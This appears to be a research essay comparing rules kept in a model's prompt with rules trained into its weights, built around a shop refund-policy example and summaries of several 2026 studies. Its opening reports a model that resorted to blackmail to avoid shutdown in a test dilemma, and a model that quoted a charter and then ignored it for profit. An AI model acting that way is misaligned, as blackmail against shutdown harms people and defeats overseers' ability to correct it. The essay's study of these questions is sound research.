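Results from training on the stories and the advice data support the view that training changed the model's disposition. Both improved behaviour in dilemmas they didn't describe, and the model that blackmailed had already thought of the word "blackmail". After the advice training, a model in the same scenario considered five options, weighed them differently, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles and accepted the shutdown. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora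 and colleagues, 2026) also found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved scores on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training.

A disposition can be too broad. When Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification on unclear questions, the model began asking for it even on "What is 1+1?" A disposition can also depend on cues, as the effect of Claude's name shows.

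*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the two readings, because it uses invented rules that a model could not infer from good character alone. The models choose which ship to send on a trading run, either by following a seven-clause charter or by picking the highest profit. The researchers trained models on documents about the whole charter, then on examples that demonstrated only five clauses. On the other two clauses, the larger model chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. A smaller model rose from 26% to 37%. These modest gains probably reflect recall of the clauses. They shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

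In another experiment, the training examples were consistent with both following the charter and seeking profit. The model that had read about the charter followed it in 90% of the cases where the two conflicted. When the researchers replaced 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%, though the model still knew the clauses and still claimed to prefer following rules. In a separate test with reinforcement learning, a model that reasoned before choosing also sometimes recalled the charter without following it, quoting it word for word and then picking the profitable ship.

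The refund rule is more like a charter clause than the rule against blackmail. A well-disposed assistant might treat customers honestly without recalling any policy, but it can't work out from good character that the limit is 30 days. It has to recall the stored rule, and Anthropic's results with the dilemmas don't show how reliably a model would do that.

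## Does internalizing a rule remove the salience problem or move it?

An assistant that has to recall a 30-day limit depends on a step that it could skip if the limit were in its prompt. A rule in the weights governs an answer only if all four steps from encoding to compliance succeed. For a rule in the prompt, noticing takes the place of encoding and recall. The two probabilities are

$$P_{\text{prompt}} = n \times a \times f \qquad\qquad P_{\text{weights}} = e \times r \times a' \times f'$$

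where $n$ is the chance of noticing the rule, $e$ of having encoded it and $r$ of recalling it. The letters $a$ and $f$ stand for judging correctly and following, and the primes allow these to differ when the model works from memory. Training takes $n$ out of the chain, so in a narrow sense it does remove the salience problem. But it also adds $r$, which may depend on the input just as much.

### A worked example with invented numbers

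The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the shop's assistant judges cases correctly 90% of the time and follows its judgement 95% of the time, whether the refund rule is in its prompt or its weights. Both steps succeed 85.5% of the time. A rule in the prompt gets harder to notice as the prompt fills up with other rules. Recalling a rule from the weights depends on how familiar the message is, not on the length of the prompt. The probability that the assistant has encoded the refund rule is 0.97. If it has, it recalls the rule 95% of the time for "I'd like a refund on an order I placed 45 days ago" and 70% of the time for the complaint about the Easter boots.

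| Where the rule is | Chance of noticing or recalling it, 45-day message | Same, boots message | Rule governs the answer, 45-day message | Same, boots message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 10 rules | 0.98 | 0.95 | 84% | 81% |
| Prompt with 80 rules | 0.85 | 0.80 | 73% | 68% |
| Prompt with 200 rules | 0.65 | 0.60 | 56% | 51% |
| Weights | 0.92 | 0.68 | 79% | 58% |

With 10 rules the prompt works better for both messages, and with 200 rules the weights do. With 80 rules, training wins on the familiar message and loses on the unfamiliar one, so the better choice depends on the customers. If a share $u$ of them write unfamiliar messages, the two routes are equally good when

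$$0.85(1-u) + 0.80u = 0.92(1-u) + 0.68u$$

which gives $u \approx 0.37$. A shop where more than 37% of messages are unfamiliar should leave the rule in the prompt.

Small changes to the assumptions reverse these results. The table assumes that recall stays the same however many rules the developer trains in. If 200 trained rules interfered with one another and recall for the boots message fell from 70% to 60%, the prompt would do slightly better. The table also assumes that the assistant judges as well from memory as from the prompt. If it sometimes recalled 60 days instead of 30, and judged correctly only 80% of the time, the prompt would do better on the familiar message with 80 rules.

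Nobody seems to have measured all these quantities for the same set of rules. Eliav warns that the number of rules at which obedience collapses is specific to the models tested, and that the test used rules a program could check exactly. The published recall rates are for facts, not rules.

### Recognizing a rule or recalling it

The case that training only moves the problem rests on the difference between recognition and recall. If the refund clause is in the prompt, the model needs to recognize that it matches the complaint, but if the clause is in the weights, the model must recall it from the complaint. Models can often recognize facts that they can't recall, so training would replace an easier task with a harder one.

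This is an inference from studies of facts, and it could fail for rules in two ways. A prompt with 200 rules is much harder than a question with four options, because nothing indicates that one of the 200 is the right one. A trained model may also act on a rule without stating it, like the recipe model that avoided garlic and butter but could hardly list what it avoided.

People also often fail to use solutions they already know. In 1980, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads, so he sends small groups along several roads at once. The participants then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.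 Only a minority used the story unprompted, but most found the solution once they were told that the story might help. The hint didn't mention rays or tumours, so the participants already remembered what they needed but hadn't connected it to the problem.

The boots message gives the assistant no such hint. *FaithfulBench* (2026) offers a closer parallel for models. It tested whether five models give advice that respects a user's religious or philosophical tradition, on a scale from −1 to +1. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored +0.09 when users didn't mention their tradition, +0.54 when they named it in one line, and +0.91 when the prompt also contained a guide to it. That line didn't explain what the tradition requires, so more than half of the gain came from knowledge the model already had. But unlike Gick and Holyoak's hint, it also gave the model new information about the user.

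The same study suggests that a model holds on to recalled content less firmly than to text in its prompt. When the prompt gave only the tradition's name, models gave up at least part of about one in six correct first answers after users pushed back, for example by asking for a secular answer. The study also compared pairs of conversations in which users asked for secular advice, with the same model and scenario in each pair. In 424 pairs, the model held its position with the guide in its prompt and conceded without it, and in 54 pairs the reverse happened. AI judges did all the scoring. If rules behave the same way, $f'$ would be lower than $f$, and a customer could more easily argue the assistant out of a policy it had only recalled than out of one in its prompt.

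### What economic models of attention predict

Economists have studied a similar problem in human choice, where people overlook taxes, fees or features that matter. Gabaix, in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, describes a person who makes decisions using a simplified picture of the world that includes only the most important variables. Attention is costly, so the person spends it where it pays. A simple formula that captures the idea is

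$$m = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\kappa}{s}\right)$$

where $m$ is the attention that a feature gets, $s$ is how much the feature usually matters and $\kappa$ is the cost of attending to it. With $\kappa = 1$, a feature with $s = 4$ gets three quarters of full attention, and a feature with $s = 0.5$ gets none.

If a model treats the rules in its prompt this way, it will neglect a rule that matters for one message in 500, even on the message where it matters. The same prediction applies to training, since a rule that affects one training example in 500 contributes little to the loss, so the model may never encode it properly. But the developer can raise $s$ for a rare but important rule by making it appear more often in training. In a prompt, the closest equivalent is to repeat or emphasize the rule, which takes attention from the others.

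Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2020), in *Memory, Attention, and Choice*, start from memory. In their model, each option a person considers brings similar past experiences to mind, and these form a norm against which the person judges the option. A traveller who has only bought water downtown is shocked by the price at an airport and may refuse to pay it, while a frequent flyer recalls other airports and thinks the price is normal. Experiences that are more similar to the cue crowd out the rest. One way to write this is

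$$r_k = \frac{S(c, k)}{\sum_j S(c, j)}$$

where $S(c,k)$ is the similarity between the cue $c$ and the memory $k$.

In the shop example, suppose the 45-day message has a similarity of 0.8 to the training conversations about late refunds, 0.1 to those about faulty goods and 0.1 to everything else. The model then recalls the refund rule 80% of the time. For the boots message, which includes the phrase "nothing but trouble", the similarities might be 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which lowers recall to 30%. If the developer then trains in a policy on exchanges that has a similarity of 0.2 to the boots message, recall of the refund rule falls to 25%, even though the rule itself hasn't changed. On this account, internalizing the rules moves the competition between them from attention in the prompt to recall from the weights.

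Bordalo and colleagues also predict that people will behave unstably in new contexts, because they judge those contexts by norms from old ones. By the same reasoning, an internalized rule should work well on familiar complaints and erratically on unfamiliar ones. Putting the rule in the prompt would help, since its text is then present whatever the complaint resembles, but surprising details in the message could still draw attention away from the rule.

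In Gabaix's model, people neglect what rarely matters, whereas in Bordalo and colleagues' model, they fail to think of things that don't resemble the current situation. A developer could tell these failures apart by testing a rare rule on a familiar message and a common rule on an unfamiliar one. Both theories describe people, so they suggest hypotheses about language models but aren't evidence about them.

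### Applying a rule that is in view

If $a$ and $f$ are low, the choice between prompt and weights matters much less, because both routes depend on them. In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle a long list of complicated rules. They collected simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and books, then added conditions, exceptions, conflicts and priorities to make them more complex. Each of the 96 scenarios required five rules but never quoted them. The model received a scenario with 200 rules and had to cite the ones it used.

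The best of 11 models cited 72.9% of the five rules when they all came from the same kind of source, and the best cited 62.5% when they came from different kinds. The researchers call this measure rule recall, but since the rules were in the input, it is closer to a measure of noticing. Part of the difficulty came from the irrelevant rules. MiniMax-M2.7 cited 58.5% of the required rules when given the list of 200 and 84.8% when given only the five it needed, so it still missed about 15% with no irrelevant rules present.

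Models often misapplied the rules they found. Among answers that cited all five rules, 65.6% misapplied at least one. Models did worst at applying exceptions, getting 34.6% of them right. The study's introduction gives the example of a refund policy that lets customers return items within seven days, bars returns of opened items, and makes an exception for defective ones. Boots that have been "nothing but trouble" may be defective, so an assistant for a shop with such an exception would need to consider two rules. These numbers probably understate what the best models can do, because Yu and colleagues turned off or limited the models' reasoning. They also designed the scenarios to be harder than most customer complaints.

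*SafePyramid* (2026), which tests whether models can enforce a written policy in their prompt, gives similar evidence. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 54.2% on the main score, and nearly all models did worse with exceptions and conditions. One open model built for safety checks scored 23.6% when given the whole policy and 52.4% when given one rule at a time. Leading general-purpose models gained less from getting the rules one at a time. So a small model may fail mainly because the prompt has too many rules, which training could help with, while a large one may fail because the rules are hard to apply.

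*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured whether AI agents knew a rule separately from whether they carried it out. The agents were given 160 tasks on a computer or with a simulated robot. Each task had an arbitrary rule, such as which letter case to use in a notification, with three versions that required different behaviour in the same situation. Before acting, the agent answered a multiple-choice question about the rule. When GPT-6 Astra learned the rules from videos, it answered 97.3% of the questions about computer tasks correctly but completed only 57.7% of the tasks. On robot tasks, it answered 98.0% correctly and completed 19.6%. Across three models, the agents identified the rule but failed to carry it out in 53% to 69% of cases.

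Many of these failures have little to do with obedience, since an agent can know where an object should go and still fail to move the robot's arm there. The assistant should succeed far more often at offering store credit, which takes one sentence. The experiment's rule also always applied, so the experiment did not test whether an agent can judge when a rule applies. Still, the result suggests that developers can misdiagnose failures. A developer who sees an agent break a rule in a long prompt may conclude that it overlooked the rule and train the rule in. If the agent had identified the rule and failed at a later step, that training would not fix that step.

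### Keeping a rule within its scope

Text in the prompt can also be so salient that a model follows a rule where it doesn't apply. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models several worked examples that all fit a false rule, with wording that marked the rule as, for instance, somebody's personal theory. They then asked a question about the real world. Among answers that matched either the real rule or the false one, those of the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed the real rule only 55% of the time. The other five commercial and open models listed did so 14% to 45% of the time.

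In base models (those with pretraining only), removing the worked examples raised the share of real-world answers by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for removing the statement of the theory. Larger base models were better at learning from examples in general but slightly worse at this test. Similarly, if the shop's prompt still contained sample conversations from last year's promotion, when late refunds were allowed, a model might imitate them despite a note that the promotion had ended.

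Li and colleagues partly solved this problem by training models on pairs of examples that shared a question but differed in whether the demonstrated rule applied. This raised accuracy on the real-world answers by an average of 9.2% across four models and also improved ordinary learning from examples. Training on pairs of refund requests that differ only in whether they are late would help the shop in the same way.

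Models show the same weakness with facts, but having the right passage in the prompt prevents most of the errors. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models true passages about the wrong year, place or person, such as California's minimum wage in 2016 for a question about 2015. Asked directly, the models judged only 62% of these passages to be out of scope, although each passage stated its scope. Even when they judged correctly, they gave the misleading answer to 20% of the questions. On questions that the models could answer unaided, the out-of-scope passage changed 29.3% of answers to the wrong one when it was the only passage, but only 0.9% when the right passage was also there.

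If rules work similarly, a prompt that lists both the 14-day limit for electronics and the 30-day limit for shoes would protect the assistant from using the wrong one. A model that recalls a limit from its weights would lack this protection because it may recall only the limit for electronics.

Models can also misjudge the scope of norms they learned in training. *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,323 norms, some universal, such as the ban on torture, and some specific to a culture, such as the Chinese custom of never standing chopsticks upright in rice. Six models could tell the two kinds apart with at least 97% accuracy. But when shown statements that got a norm's scope wrong, for example by presenting a local custom as binding on everyone, they accepted the mistake or gave further wrong advice in 40–42% of cases. GPT-5.5 wrote the statements and judged the responses,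 so the exact rate depends on its judgement. Still, the models plainly often failed to apply a distinction they could make when asked to classify norms.

### Three ways that training might remove the problem

The opposing view is that a well-trained model doesn't need to recall individual rules, because it may have acquired a general disposition, may have learned reasons that cover new cases, or may be able to reason its way to the right rule.

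*SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for a general disposition. It examines skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent can load when needed. Of 3.35 million logged agent runs, only 3.2% successfully loaded a skill and then continued working. Some of the other runs surely didn't need a skill, but the figure suggests that letting a model look up rules brings back a form of the recall problem, because the model has to start the lookup itself.

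Liu and colleagues took successful runs, deleted the skill's text and the steps that loaded it, and trained models on the remaining actions. An AI judge then compared the trained models with the originals on tasks where the skill's text was missing. It preferred the work of a trained model with 8 billion weights in 82.8% of comparisons, and in 82.2% for skills that had not appeared in the training data. A model can't recall instructions it never trained on, so most of this gain must come from better general working habits.

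After training, the models loaded skills less often on tasks that did require one because they depended on private information or an outside system. The 8-billion-weight model's rate fell from 50.0% to 13.2%, and a 72-billion-weight model's fell from 65.4% to 7.0%. Mixing in examples where the agent did load a skill brought both rates back to about their original levels but lost some of the improvement. For the shop, the risk is an assistant that handles complaints skilfully but no longer checks the refund limit. The experiment had no condition with the skill's text in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether training a skill into the weights works better than putting it in the prompt.

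A disposition learned from examples also leaves open which rule the model has learned. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, take up a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein's writings. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Everything they have done fits ordinary addition, but it also fits "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

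Their past calculations don't determine which of the two rules they were following. Similarly, if every training conversation in the shop concerned an order under $500, the examples would fit "store credit after 30 days" and "store credit after 30 days, unless the order cost more than $500" equally well.

Barman and colleagues found that models added numbers almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed at greater lengths. Six remedies from earlier work often extended the range, some by a lot, but none removed the collapse. Part of the collapse may come from execution, since long addition is difficult to carry out even for someone who knows the rule. A refund decision doesn't have this difficulty, because it doesn't get longer as the order gets more expensive. Still, the result is a good reason to include a few extreme cases in both training and tests.

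Whether a disposition spreads may depend on the setting in which the model acquired it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) proposes that a model has a default persona, which its more specialized roles share. On this account, behaviour trained under the default persona spreads to other contexts, while behaviour trained under a distant role stays within that role. Across 120 fine-tuned versions of several models, behaviour tended to generalize more narrowly the further the training role was from the default persona, with a correlation of 0.72 for one 4-billion-weight model. If a shop trains a rule into its assistant while the assistant plays an unusual character, the assistant may therefore follow the rule only in that character.

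Knowing the reasons for a rule could help a model apply it to cases unlike any in training, and training on reasons did help Anthropic's models in unfamiliar dilemmas. But a reason often doesn't determine a rule's exact limit. An assistant that knows the shop can't resell old stock could work out that boots returned after two years don't qualify for a refund. It would still have to recall the limit to know that 35 days is too late and 25 days isn't, since the same reason fits a limit of 20 days or 60.

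The remaining possibility is that the model creates its own cue by reasoning before it answers, which recovers about half of the facts that models store but can't recall directly. This improves $r$ without necessarily improving $a$. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) had models quote the regulatory clause they considered most relevant before judging whether something complied. This produced no significant improvement across five models and two groups of cases, and one 7-billion-weight model became 2.8 points less accurate on the cases that quoting was meant to help. Most of the models were small and none was recent, so stronger reasoning models may do better. But quoting helps little if the model picks the wrong clause or misreads the right one.

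### Distilling a prompt into the weights

The most direct way to compare the two routes is to move the same text from one to the other. In context distillation, a student model learns to answer without a prompt as a teacher model answers with it. Training reduces the distance $D$ between two probability distributions over answers $y$:

$$\min_\theta \; D\big(p_\theta(y \mid x),\; p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid c, x)\big)$$

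Here $c$ is the text in the teacher's prompt, and $x$ is the user's message, which both models see. Deliberative alignment, which deletes the specification before training, is a related method.

Distilling a prompt into a model's weights can work as well as keeping the prompt, or better. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights scored 75.0% on a set of mathematics problems without help and 77.6% with helpful text in its prompt. It scored 78.5% after ordinary distillation and 79.7% after a version that trains on the student model's own attempts. Fine-tuning also seems to help models keep to a role. In *Point of Order* (2025), which simulated long public meetings, one measure of persona drift averaged 0.080 for fine-tuned models and 0.128 for models given only a prompt. The fine-tuned models drifted less in 12 of 18 comparisons. *Point of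 Order* suggests that the transcript looked more like the training data as it grew, so the input may have been supplying better cues later in the meeting.

Better scores don't prove that the content of the prompt has moved into the weights. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) reports a test that replaced the correct solutions in the teacher's prompt with generic instructions to be brief, decisive or critical. Distilling these instructions also improved performance a great deal, sometimes more than distilling the solutions did. The researchers suggest that much of the benefit comes from making the model less uncertain in general. A fair test for rules should therefore use arbitrary details, such as a 30-day limit, that a model can't get right by being more decisive.

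A developer can train the rule in and also leave it in the prompt, but the two routes can interfere with each other. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that after distillation, putting the original text back in the prompt can turn correct answers into wrong ones. If the routes failed independently, both would fail on the boots message in the shop with 80 rules only $0.20 \times 0.32 \approx 6\%$ of the time. Because they may not be independent, a developer who wants to use both should test them together.

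### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares the two routes on both familiar and unfamiliar cases of the same behavioural rules, and apparently no other published study does. Lampinen and colleagues came close by giving models the same material either in the prompt or through fine-tuning and testing several kinds of generalization, but the material was mainly facts. The system prompts in the distillation study were closer to rules, but the researchers tested them on held-out examples from the same datasets. Their test on different material measured general instruction-following instead of the distilled prompts.

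The missing experiment would use a few hundred invented policies with arbitrary details. One group of models would get the policies in the prompt, another would learn them in training, a third would get both, and a fourth neither. The number of policies would vary from 10 to 200. Each policy would come with messages that resemble the training conversations, messages that describe the same situation in different words, and messages that fall just outside the rule, such as a request after 25 days. The last kind would identify models that offer store credit to everyone.

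The researchers would also show each model one policy at a time beside each message. With a single rule in view, noticing should be nearly certain, so the success rate would estimate $a \times f$. Dividing the other success rates by it would give estimates of $n$ for the prompt and, if the model judges and complies equally well from memory, of $e \times r$ for the weights. Cue dependence would show up as a larger drop on unfamiliar messages for trained rules than for rules in the prompt:

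$$\Delta = (W_{\text{familiar}} - W_{\text{unfamiliar}}) - (P_{\text{familiar}} - P_{\text{unfamiliar}})$$

where $W$ and $P$ are the success rates with the rule in the weights and in the prompt. In the invented example with 80 rules, $\Delta$ is $(79 - 58) - (73 - 68) = 16$ points. If internalizing removes the salience problem, $\Delta$ should be near zero and the trained models should do equally well with 10 policies or 200. If it moves the problem, $\Delta$ should be large, and recall may also fall as the developer trains in more policies that resemble one another.

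*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) uses part of this design. Its researchers trained eleven small models to imitate a larger one that follows policy, then tested them on new cases of the three task types in the training data and on two new types, timesheets and work orders. They count the training as effective only if it reliably removes at least half of the problem and doesn't make the model ask needless questions about ordinary items. Adding a group of models with the policy in the prompt would allow a comparison of the two routes.

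Such an experiment would be affordable. With 400 messages in each of the four conditions and success rates near 70%, the standard error of $\Delta$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{400}} \approx 4.6 \text{ points}$$

which is small enough to detect a gap of 16 points. The 400 messages should cover many different policies, because a model might handle one refund rule well only because thousands of other shops have the same one.
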